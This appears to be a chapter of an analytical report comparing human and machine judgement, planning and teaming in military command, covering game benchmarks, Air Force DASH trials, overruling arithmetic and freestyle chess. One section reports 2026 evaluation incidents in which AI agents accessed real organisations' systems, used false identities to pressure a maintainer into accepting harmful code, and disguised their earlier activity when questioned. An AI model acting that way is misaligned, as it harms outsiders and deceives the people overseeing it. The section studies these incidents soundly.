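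The lower figure is the right one for comparing models or measuring progress since March. The higher one may be a better guide to what a fielded system could do, because its designers would let it keep its reasoning, just as human players remember theirs. ARC Prize's results also suggest that most of Astra's trouble in the standard set-up came from losing track of its earlier reasoning. With its reasoning preserved, it scored 96.7% even on the setting that allowed no extended reasoning, while its standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting.

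ARC Prize also compared Astra with the human players in the set-up that preserved its reasoning. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is a demanding standard because it counts only people who completed the level. But the people had no scratch pad, while Astra kept precise notes in a private shorthand, recording where objects were and the required order of actions. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure because it thought a machine might need far more exploration even when it solved a game.

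These results contradict the Ministry's general statement that machines tend to fail when a problem is wildly different. They also come close to the limit in the preface to the 2018 note, because Astra learned the games without modification. But ARC Prize declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

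The games differ widely from the situations a military operator faces. One game has guards and moving patrols, but they follow fixed rules, while a real patrol may change its route after someone slips past it. A wrong move in the game only uses up an action. The player also knows from the start that the game is new, but nobody told the crew of the Vincennes that the approaching aircraft was not the kind they had prepared for. A machine that learns new rules quickly may still not notice when the old ones no longer apply.

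### Shifted data and deception

Distribution shift occurs when the data a machine receives in use differ from the data its developers trained it on. A detector trained to recognise armoured vehicles from summer photographs may do badly when snow covers them. Unless its designers have given it a way to recognise unfamiliar images, it will still label them, perhaps with high confidence. Patriot's automatic mode had the same problem without machine learning, because its logic came from a system built for a different job.

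Developers can retrain the machine on the new data, but that takes time and someone has to realise it is necessary. Models that learn while they work, as Astra did in the games, offer a quicker remedy. The UK Ministry of Defence suggested in a 2018 footnote that methods needing little data might eventually overtake those that need a lot, and help to explore new problems. A model that learns as it works would handle an armoured vehicle in the snow much more easily, provided it detected that something was unfamiliar.

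An opponent can also cause a shift deliberately. In paragraph 3.14 the Ministry describes how forces achieve surprise through hiding, feints and decoys, and predicts that rival AI systems will fight fast battles of "pattern detection, deception and spoofing". It expects an automated system to lack initiative when the enemy does something unexpected, but not to suffer the shock that can paralyse people's decision-making. Shock and stress are relevant to the Vincennes case, where the crew misread their screens during a battle. A machine might respond to surprise better than a frightened person, though less imaginatively than a calm one.

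Decoys work by imitating the features an observer looks for. An inflatable tank with a heater inside has roughly the right shape and warmth, so it may fool both a human analyst and an image-recognition system. Changes to a picture that people can't see, like those that made an AI classify a panda as a gibbon, fool only the machine. This weakness doesn't make machines worse than people at detecting every kind of trick.

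The usual defence against a decoy is to look for evidence that is hard to fake. A real tank leaves tracks, burns fuel and has a crew who eat and talk on the radio. Software can compare far more of this evidence than an analyst has time for. A person may be better at asking why the enemy parked a tank in full view, which requires some idea of what the enemy wants observers to believe. Scores on ordinary image tests give little help in deciding which ability matters more, because nobody chose the images to mislead the system.

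### Agents that acted on real systems

In 2026 some AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) misjudged or ignored the boundary between a test and the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing its records, and blamed misconfigured test environments run by other companies. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, adds that the three cases involved six of 141,006 test runs, and that in each case the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access.

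The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a more troubling case in its own work that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. It had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

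In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, using false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

In these events, the agent may not have realised that its targets were real, which would be a failure to read context, or it may have realised and carried on, which would be a failure to keep within limits. The Anthropic cases fit the first explanation better, because the people who set the task had given the model false information about where it was. A careful human tester with the same briefing might have made the same initial mistake, though one hopes the tester would stop on finding signs of a live company.

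The evidence from the AISI runs is mixed. Some of the agent's instructions were faulty and led it to conclude, wrongly, that the challenge could not be solved within the permitted scope. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. When someone questioned the agent's code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This suggests that the agent understood that people would object, although it might have done the same if it believed they were characters in a fictional exercise.

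Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", a name that suggests the folk-tale genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The failure here is closer to breaking a limit that nobody had spelled out. A human contractor would normally understand without being told that a training exercise does not permit him to deceive strangers.

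One way to distinguish the explanations would be to repeat the task in a sealed copy of the internet and convince the agent that the people and systems outside the exercise were real. If the agent then left them alone, the original problem was context, and if it carried on, the problem was limits.

Human-machine teams need to know whether a machine lacked context or ignored its limits, because the remedies differ. Better information can correct a lack of context, but a machine that ignores limits might only get better at evading them as its understanding improves. The crew of the Vincennes misread the situation and shot down an airliner, but Fogarty found that they followed the rules of engagement. The captain asked for permission to fire, the ship warned the aircraft repeatedly, and he held his fire at 20 miles, although he had said he would engage at that range.

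### What the person on the spot can still do better

In reading context, a person who is physically present has the clearest advantage over a machine in the information available to them. A soldier in a village hears an interpreter hesitate, smells fuel in a barn and sees that the market is empty on a market day. A machine that receives only a drone's video has none of this information. The advantage comes from access, so a machine with better sensors in the same place would reduce it, and a headquarters planner who watches the same video as the software does not have it.

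Local background knowledge gives the person a similar advantage. Current models are trained on far more text about how insurgencies work or what a particular rifle looks like than any soldier has read. But that text leaves out local details nobody has written down, such as that the farmer at the crossroads always waves unless there are strangers in his house. A unit that recorded such details could give its machines part of this knowledge, though soldiers often can't say exactly what made them uneasy.

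It is unclear whether people are better than machines at noticing that a situation is not the kind they expected. The officer who called out that the aircraft might be an airliner showed this skill, but most of the people around him, who had the same equipment, did not. The puzzles show that machines can learn unfamiliar rules, but don't test whether they notice an unannounced change. The maintainer who refused the agent's code saw through a deception, but he was examining one suspicious contribution, not fifty tracks with a minute to decide.

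A fair comparison of people and machines would hide a few unexpected cases among many ordinary ones, and use people with realistic training under realistic pressure. In 1988, Fogarty recommended similar training for crews, in which some of the drones in live missile exercises would fly like airliners, with the proper codes, close to simulated attackers. The same exercise could test the software alongside the crews, provided its developers did not know which drones were imitating airliners.

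## Planning and courses of action

Planning turns an understanding of the situation into actions a force can take. UK documents make a weaker case for human skill in planning than in any other area, since the 2025 concept proposes AI tools to make up for the limits of human planners. The evidence is also more direct than it is for judgement or context, because in 2025 the US Air Force gave military staff and software the same planning problems.

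### Five steps

Military staffs divide up planning in different ways, but it usually involves five steps. A problem from the American trials, involving a disabled navy ship adrift, illustrates them. In the version used here, a British headquarters has to protect the ship as the current carries it towards a hostile coast.

The staff first frame the problem by settling whether the aim is to save the ship or only its crew, how many hours they have, and what the commander will not allow, such as strikes on the mainland. They then generate options, such as sending a tug under fighter cover, jamming the coastal radars while a destroyer tows the ship, or taking off the crew and sinking the ship. Next they check feasibility, such as whether the tug can arrive in time and the fighters have enough fuel to stay overhead. They compare the workable options, perhaps weighing six hours of danger for the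 tug's crew against the loss of the ship. Finally, the commander chooses one and orders it.

| Step | Side that the UK documents favour |
|---|---|
| Framing the problem | People, though the 2025 concept wants AI to propose parts of a campaign's design |
| Generating options | Increasingly machines, which recommend options to people |
| Checking feasibility | Both: software looks for flaws in the staff's assumptions, and people step in when events go beyond what machines can handle |
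| Comparing options | Both: AI models threats and the enemy's likely responses, and commanders assess the risk |
| Choosing | People |

The information note *Decision-making* (Walker and Smeddle, May 2024) has the clearest statement on framing, which is that people supply the context, goals and constraints. On choosing a plan, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 concept uses NATO's definition of command as an authority vested in a member of the armed forces. The same concept warns that a commander may have very little control over civilian agencies and other partners, and may have to win their cooperation. A plan could therefore pass every feasibility check and still fail because a partner refuses to take part.

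### DASH 2: matching weapons to targets

The American trials are called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each, software teams build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, and the Air Force measures what the tools add. The Air Force has broken command and control into 52 separate decisions, and each of the first three trials dealt with one of them. The first, in April 2025, covered deciding which actions against a given object are possible, permissible and desirable. The Air Force claimed that software made this seven times faster, and the colonel in charge said the machines' errors were on a par with human error (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

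DASH 2, in July, focused on "matching effectors", which means finding the best available weapon for an identified target. Six companies and one military team had two weeks to write their software. In the final demonstrations, the Air Force compared crews working alone with crews using the software. The experiment covered part of generating options, since the crews already had a target and did not have to decide what to do about it.

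Officials gave different figures for the results:

| Source | Speed | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Official release | Software answered in under ten seconds | 30 times as many as human-only teams |
| Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project | Software was 16 times faster | 30 times as many |
| Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the project | About 8 seconds, against about 16 minutes | 10, against 3 |

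The first row comes from the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), and the second from DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Claude gave his figures to reporters at a conference in September. They make the software 120 times faster, or 400 times faster if the time is divided by the number of options, as Breaking Defense did. Ohlund did not explain his figure of 16, which may include the time that crews took to read the recommendations. The software was much faster by every figure, but the figures are too inconsistent to tell by how much.

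Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, roughly 300 per problem. At one solution every 0.6 seconds, no crew could have checked them all. The tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the state of the battle, and a crew would presumably look only at the top few. The published results do not show how often the top-ranked option was the best one.

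The U.S. Department of War said the software was about as accurate as people but gave no figure for human accuracy. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. Ohlund thought that correcting one algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%, but nobody has published results with the correction.

Claude was more cautious, and told reporters that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. This error was an omission, although the headline calls such errors hallucinations. Omissions are harder to notice than nonsense, and a battle manager has to know how the sensor works to see that the plan will fail. Claude's remarks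 can still be consistent with the official claim, because human planners make mistakes too.

Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. He took this as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better.

Claude expected the error rate to fall, since two weeks had not been long enough to build in checks. He wanted a person in the process "for the foreseeable future" to make sure plans were viable. He also thought somebody would always have to decide whether an action was the right thing to do. Better software would remove the need for a person to check viability, but not the need for a person to make that decision.

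### DASH 3: planning a whole action

DASH 3 gave software a larger share of planning. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* dates it to December 2025, but Air Force photographs show it under way on 24 September. Six companies and one military team again built the tools. The human planners were Americans, Canadians and members of the Royal Air Force. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the allied operators took turns with the Americans in the same positions. The published results do not separate the planners by country, so they do not show how the British performed.

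The task was to produce a "battle course of action", a sequence of actions that fits the commander's intent and includes all the support it needs. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could attack from several directions. Each route has its own risks and needs different refuelling aircraft, intelligence and help against air defences. Planners also had to find new bases for aircraft whose home airfield was damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal, and protect the drifting ship.

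*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, January 2026), an Air Force press release, reports that the software produced courses of action in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. Of the best tool's options, 97% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those produced by people. The organisers monitored the tools for hallucinations and observed none.

The Ministry of Defence argued in 2018 that people cope better than machines when a problem is new. The Air Force chose unfamiliar problems to stretch the human planners, who did much worse than the best machine. This result challenges the claim that people are better at planning under uncertainty.

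### Whether the 97% can be trusted

The headline figure is the best tool's score, and the average for all the tools has not been published. The best of several scores tends to overstate how good the winner is. Suppose that seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans, and that every plan had a 90% chance of being valid. The top tool's most likely score would be 29 out of 30, or 97%, which is above its true rate. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Ashley Nguyen, an American lieutenant who took part, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a good starting point.

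Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports Ohlund's caveats about the human planners, which the press release leaves out. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites, cyber attacks and jamming. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners had an hour, the organisers deliberately put them under stress, and they had to use unclassified approximations of their usual data. In a real headquarters a planner could ask a specialist in each field, so a full staff would probably do better than 48%.

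Ohlund said that people and software in DASH 3 both received about 20 pages of briefing, with the commander's intent and tables of statistics on missiles and jammers. Many of the people felt overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best software retained everything. The 1951 list counted this kind of recall as a human strength, but here the software was better at it. The problems were unfamiliar, but the briefing contained most of what a planner needed to know, so DASH 3 is weaker evidence about situations where no such briefing exists.

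Developers at the company that scored 97% had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The score therefore reflects their preparation as well as the software's performance, and a headquarters that received a new intelligence report during a battle might not have time to prepare it in the same way.

The Air Force set the problems and graded the plans. The published accounts do not give the grading criteria, the number of plans on each side, or whether the graders knew which plans came from machines. The missing number is probably the least serious gap, because even with only 30 plans on each side, a difference between 48% and 97% would be very unlikely to arise by chance. However, plans from the same tool or crew resemble each other, so 30 plans might provide much less evidence than 30 independent ones. Whether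 the graders knew where each plan came from could matter more, particularly if they wanted the project to succeed.

Weather is another gap. Claude had given it as an example of what the software missed in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully represent it, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the trial, told SIGNAL Media that weather was a key focus, while Ohlund told Henley that it was not a primary one. An announced airfield closure is much easier to plan around than cloud that hides a target from one kind of sensor, so the 97% does not show that the software had stopped making the mistake Claude described.

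These numbers all come from press releases and interviews, and the Air Force does not appear to have published a technical report. The releases are also imprecise. One paragraph of the January release describes the machines as up to 90% faster and gives their time as "under one minute", but taking 90% off 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes. A fuller record probably exists, since researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on performance and workload during DASH 2.

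None of these problems makes it likely that the human planners were better at this task. Closing a gap of 49 percentage points would take a large bias in the grading or a much stronger human team. The trial supports the fairly narrow conclusion that good software can produce a workable plan faster and more often than a crew outside its specialism, once someone has stated the problem and put the relevant facts in order.

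Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's scheme, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, and the errors were unrelated and went uncaught, only about 67% of plans would contain no mistakes.

### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force began to link the steps. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes an experiment called MASH, in which one tool recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the available weapons, and a third added supporting forces. The tools could come from different companies. Officers looked for faults in the software's reasoning and reported any they found to the developers, who sat behind them. Four allied nations observed, but Henley does not name them.

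Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now do five or six jobs in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken the week before. He called the options accurate, but there are no accuracy figures to compare with those of DASH 3. Ohlund said in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop, 2026) that the analysis was not finished but early trends showed a significant gain in speed.

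The next DASH took place in July. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that veteran operators wrote the scenario and that the rules of engagement changed while the crews were working. Software showed the crews and developers how each trial was going in real time, but the Air Force did not release the results. The July round would have been a better test of uncertainty than DASH 3, because a plan that was valid at the start of the hour might have become unlawful by the end. Ohlund said the project was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, in which people must weigh trade-offs. Such problems will be harder to mark as valid or invalid.

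### Other kinds of machine planner

Language models were drafting plans before DASH began. In 2024 Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich, of the US Army's research laboratory, described COA-GPT, a system that took a mission in text and images, drafted courses of action within seconds, and revised them in response to the commander's comments. They tested the plans in a version of the computer game StarCraft II adapted for military scenarios and compared the results with those of other algorithms. These tests provide little evidence of how COA-GPT would have performed against a trained staff, and the models behind it are now several generations old.

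Planning software does not have to use a language model. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes software for ground forces that are already fighting. It searches systematically for better starting arrangements and evaluates the alternatives by simulation. In some cases it can finish the whole analysis in time to be useful. In others, it might show the commander results as it finds them. The study leaves open how to group the results so that a commander can make sense of them, and how the commander and the software should interact. These questions matter more as the number of options grows.

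Some tools that sound like planners only look things up. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) tested software that finds passages in a 1985 manual of fighter tactics and has a language model write an answer. Three Brazilian fighter pilots rated three models' answers to five questions on a scale from 1 to 5. For the question of why fighters should fly in pairs, the models' average ratings were between 4 and 4.67. The three pilots' ratings suggest that a model can explain a manual, but none of the questions required it to make a plan, and no pilot wrote answers for comparison.

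### Which steps have moved

Software's ability to frame problems is largely untested, because the Air Force did not ask software to do this in DASH 2 or DASH 3. People wrote the scenarios and stated the commander's intent, and the developers of the best tool did some of the framing when they translated the guidance. Real problems are often messier. The UK Ministry of Defence expects future operations to involve so many connected factors that some problems may not be solvable in the traditional sense. If a commander cares mainly about the sailors but the software has only been told to protect the ship, it can produce many excellent plans for protecting the ship that do not address the commander's main concern.

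Generating options is the part of planning that has moved furthest towards machines. Jacob Mucheberger, a staff sergeant who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He did not know the other services' equipment well enough to think of it. The 1951 list assigned improvisation to people, but planners can only improvise with what comes to mind, and software that searches a full list of equipment is not limited in that way. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence expected AI to develop through overlapping phases that it called augment, parallel and supersede. For well-stated tactical problems, the generation of options seems to be approaching the supersede phase.

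Machines now check feasibility for factors in the data, such as fuel, range and timing, but not clearly for factors the developers forgot, such as cloud in DASH 2. A person can find those only if there are few enough plans to examine. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the US Air Force's command and control programmes, told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that the service should keep its uses of AI narrow, so that operators still have a good idea of what the results should look like. This safeguard is sensible but hard to combine with tools whose main attraction is that they consider combinations of ships, satellites and jammers that no single operator understands.

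Machines have taken over only part of the work of comparing options. Software already ranks them, but DASH 2 and DASH 3 measured whether plans were valid, not whether they were good. A valid plan can still lose if the enemy expects it. Comparing options requires forecasting the enemy's reply to each, and the language models that played national leaders in wargames are a discouraging precedent. Ohlund told Henley that the July experiment focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, so the Air Force seems to regard forecasting the enemy's replies as the next gap to fill. Some comparisons also depend on values, such as how long to endanger a tug's crew for the sake of a ship.

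People still choose the course of action because the Air Force and the Ministry require it, and the trials did not test whether people choose better than machines. How much people decide can still change. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a human "in the loop" helps to build the decision, whereas a human "on the loop" receives recommendations that the computer has already sorted, prioritised and put in order, and then makes some final decisions. He has also said he wants computers to prepare a menu of options for the right commander. A commander on the loop keeps the authority to choose, but the software has largely determined the options, which is close to the "illusion" of a human decision that the Ministry warned about in 2018.

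DASH 2 compared crews with and without the software, and DASH 3 compared the software's plans with people's. Neither compared the plan a commander picks from the software's list with the plan the software ranks first.

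## When a person improves on the machine's decision

Premise 4 is that a team of person and machine does better than either alone. Comparing the commander's choice of plan with the software's first choice would have tested this premise where the person and the machine both work on the same decision. They do so whenever software classifies a contact, analyses a video or ranks a set of plans, and an operator then accepts or overrules the result.

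Complementarity means a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. This is a stricter test than whether the machine helps the person. Suppose an operator alone classifies 80 of 100 contacts correctly, the software alone classifies 90, and the two together classify 86. The software has helped the operator, which researchers call human augmentation, but it would classify more contacts correctly without the operator. DASH 2 compared crews with and without software, so it could show augmentation, but not whether the crews added anything to the software.

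### The arithmetic of overruling

Take 100 radar contacts, each either hostile or harmless. The machine classifies 90 of them correctly and the operator, working alone, 80. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the operator is no more likely to go wrong on the contacts that defeat the machine than on any others. The 100 contacts then divide like this:

| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
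|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 72 | 18 |
| Machine wrong | 8 | 2 |

The person and the machine disagree about 26 of the 100 contacts, and the machine is right about 18 of those. They agree about the other 74, but both are wrong about two of them. Checking disagreements will not reveal those two errors, so the team can get at most 98 contacts right.

If the operator settles every disagreement by backing the machine, the team scores 90. If the operator always sticks with their own answer, it scores 80, and if they toss a coin, it scores 85. To beat the machine, the operator has to pick the right side in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements (69%). An operator who picks correctly 60% of the time brings the team's score to about 88, which is better than a coin toss or the operator alone but worse than the machine alone.

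In general, if the machine is right with probability m and the person with probability h, the person has to settle more than this share of disagreements correctly:

m(1 − h) ÷ [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

The top of the fraction is the chance that only the machine is right, and the bottom is the chance that the operator and the machine disagree. In the table, the operator stays at 80 while the machine improves.

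| Machine's score out of 100 | Disagreements | Share the operator must settle correctly | Most the operator could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32 | 50% | 16 |
| 90 | 26 | 69% | 8 |
| 97 | 22 | 89% | 2.4 |
| 99 | 21 | 96% | 0.8 |

A better machine therefore makes the operator's job harder and less rewarding, even if the operator stays as good as ever.

Most operators accept the machine's answer by default and overrule it now and then, rather than judging each disagreement afresh. Each correct overruling adds one right answer and each mistaken one takes one away, so the team beats the machine if the operator is right more than half of the times he overrules it. This is the same test as the 69% threshold, though it sounds easier. When an operator disagrees with the 90% machine, he is right in only 8 cases out of 26, or 31%. With the 97% machine he is right in 11%.

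The operator therefore needs a further sign that this is one of the unusual cases in which he is right. With the 90% machine, the sign has to be more than 2.25 times as common when he is right as when the machine is right, because the machine is right in 18 disagreements for every 8 in which he is. With the 97% machine, it has to be about eight times as common. A filed flight plan that matches the contact's course might be such a sign. His own certainty is a much weaker sign if he is nearly as certain when he is wrong.

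### Shared errors and knowledge the machine lacks

People and machines often make the same mistakes. Both may be using the same poor radar picture, or the software may have learned from examples labelled by officers with the same training as the operator. The operator may also see the machine's label first and let it influence how they interpret the evidence. The next table keeps the scores at 90 and 80 but changes how many of the machine's ten mistakes the operator shares.

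| Mistakes in common | Disagreements | Machine right in | Share the operator must settle correctly | Best possible team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 67% | 100 |
| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 18 | 69% | 98 |
| 6 | 18 | 14 | 78% | 94 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | No overruling helps | 90 |

In the last row, the operator is right only about contacts that the machine also gets right, so his judgement cannot improve on the machine's. When the two agree, they are wrong about 3% of the time if their errors are independent, but about 7% of the time if they share six mistakes. A commander who treats the operator as an independent check will therefore be too confident. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little to judge by except the computer's classification, so they were very likely to repeat its mistake.

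An operator can improve on the machine's decisions when he has information it lacks. Suppose an airspace controller telephones the battery to identify five of the 100 contacts, and the machine, without that information, has three of the five wrong. An operator who follows the calls and otherwise always accepts the machine's answer raises the score from 90 to 93, although he would still score only about 80 on the radar picture alone. His overall skill matters less here than having information about some of the cases the machine gets wrong and accepting its answer in the others.

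A better algorithm for reading radar would not remove this gain, because radar data does not include what the controller said on the telephone. Connecting the controller's reports to the software would remove most of it, and the force would then still need the controller but not an operator to pass on the reports.

### What happened to freestyle chess

The chess tournament that the 2018 note cites for premise 4 was a freestyle event, in which players may use any help, including computers. The UK Ministry of Defence presents it as "a cautionary tale" for anyone who concludes too much from computers beating people.

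In June 2005 two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online freestyle tournament with three ordinary computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Their American ratings were 1685 and 1398, and some of the grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster, who had help from computers and a strong colleague, by 2.5 points to 1.5. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two entries using Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine with up to 32 processors, failed to reach the quarter-finals.

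In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player who had a machine but used it less well. The Ministry quotes this conclusion in full.

The process was more demanding than the word "weak" suggests. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), the winners explain that they usually narrowed the choice to three or fewer moves, based on experience or agreement among their chess programs. Each man analysed different lines, and they compared the promising ones across programs. They knew how each program tended to judge particular kinds of position and allowed for the "horizon effect", a program's failure to detect anything just beyond the number of moves it searches. Stephen had also tested the opening of the decisive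 game in hundreds of practice games against programs.

At move 23 of that game, almost every program preferred a quiet pawn move. The pair instead moved their queen to drive the opponent's queen out of the way of his own pawns, and won. One game cannot show whether the programs' move would also have won. But the two men, though weak at unaided chess, were experts on how chess programs go wrong, which is the kind of knowledge an operator needs to overrule a machine successfully.

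Machines caught up quickly. A team running Hydra won the second tournament in 2006 (ChessBase, *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). In June 2007 a program playing by itself on 32 processors came first of 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament, while the 2005 winners' team came 54th. Nickel (2007) adds in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that about half the entrants let their programs play automatically, and that five of the ten qualifiers for the final had no human help with their moves.

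People still made a difference in the final a few weeks later. Teams of people and computers took the first five places, and the program that had led the qualifiers came sixth. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) credits the teams' opening preparation in particular. The winner, Vasik Rajlich, had written the program that his machine opponent was running. One player tied for second place after intervening in only two of his nine games, so not every success was due to human help during play.

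*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* assesses the quality of moves instead of results. It uses a 2013 program to grade play in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and in contests between computers from the same years. The freestyle teams chose the program's preferred move far more often than the computers did, taking 85 of the top 100 places on that measure. However, their average mistake was slightly larger than the computers'. Some of the computers had much more time to calculate, which probably helped them. Even so, the teams' advantage was already small enough that it depended on the measure used.

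Later results are harder to interpret. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that a team won a 30-player event, but all the players had computers, so the result cannot show that the people added anything. In 2017 a program came first in a tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human-computer team came third. That ranking is not conclusive either, because a player, Ozymandias, disputes how the organisers recorded which games involved people in a forum post in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. Kasparov still said in 2017 that a person with a set of programs would beat the strongest program alone.

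People also introduced new errors. Ozymandia, in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists freestyle games that were decided by a mistyped move, and one that a player resigned under time pressure because he wrongly thought he had blundered. A program that plays its own moves avoids both problems, though the list also includes a program bug.

Correspondence chess shows most clearly how little room remained, because players have days to consider each move and championship rules do not forbid computers. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, written by a correspondence player, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. Ten people shared the title in the 33rd championship, whose final ran from 2022 to 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 games were drawn and that the only ten wins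 followed the sudden death of one of the players.

No program competed by itself in that final, so the draws do not prove that the players contributed nothing. Chess may well be a draw with perfect play, and if so, strong help on both sides leaves no mistakes to exploit. The draws still undermine the lesson the Ministry drew. In 2005 programs made mistakes that a knowledgeable amateur could learn to recognise. As the programs improved, those mistakes became rarer, and players with a better process had little left to correct. When the Ministry quoted the 2005 result, it was thirteen years old, and eleven years had passed since a program playing by itself had led a large field.

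### What the experiments find

Chess has fixed rules, but researchers have tested the same question on many other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, giving 370 comparisons in all. To put different tasks on one scale, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation is ten points, a difference of 0.23 equals 2.3 points.

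On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. The team beat the better of the two by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell short of it by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people.

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, the arrangement UK defence documents favour. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the arithmetic. A person who is better than the machine will be right in most disagreements by keeping their own answer, and has to recognise only the few cases where the machine is right.

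The standard for each team was the higher of two scores in that experiment, the people's or the machine's. When the two are close, the higher score is partly luck, which makes the standard slightly too high. This may account for some of the average loss. It also makes the gain where people were better more impressive.

The type of task mattered too. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the teams scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the machine working alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the teams scored 0.19 above it, although there were too few such comparisons to rule out chance. Drafting a course of action is closer to creating, while picking one from a ranked list is choosing from fixed options. If the pattern carries over to headquarters, people will be most useful in drafting courses of action, the part of planning that software has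 taken over fastest, and least useful in choosing between them, which the Ministry reserves for people.

That may be too much to infer from these experiments. The participants included doctors, students and people hired online for small tasks, and results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The AI systems were also old by 2026 standards.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. AI agents searched the literature, screened about 15,500 records and extracted the results from 420 papers, which yielded 1,955 comparisons. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these the team did worse than the better of the person or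 the AI alone, by 0.35.

The loss is larger than in 2024, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the difference may be chance. The change in cases where people were better than the AI is more important. In 2026, teams beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when people were. When people are stronger, a team must beat them to beat the better of the two, so the encouraging 2024 result does not clearly recur with generative AI.

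Several things could distort these figures. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. They also accepted only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of the AI systems were probably well behind the strongest models of 2026. A comparison with newer models might turn out better for teams if people have learned to work with them better, or worse because a stronger machine leaves fewer mistakes to correct.

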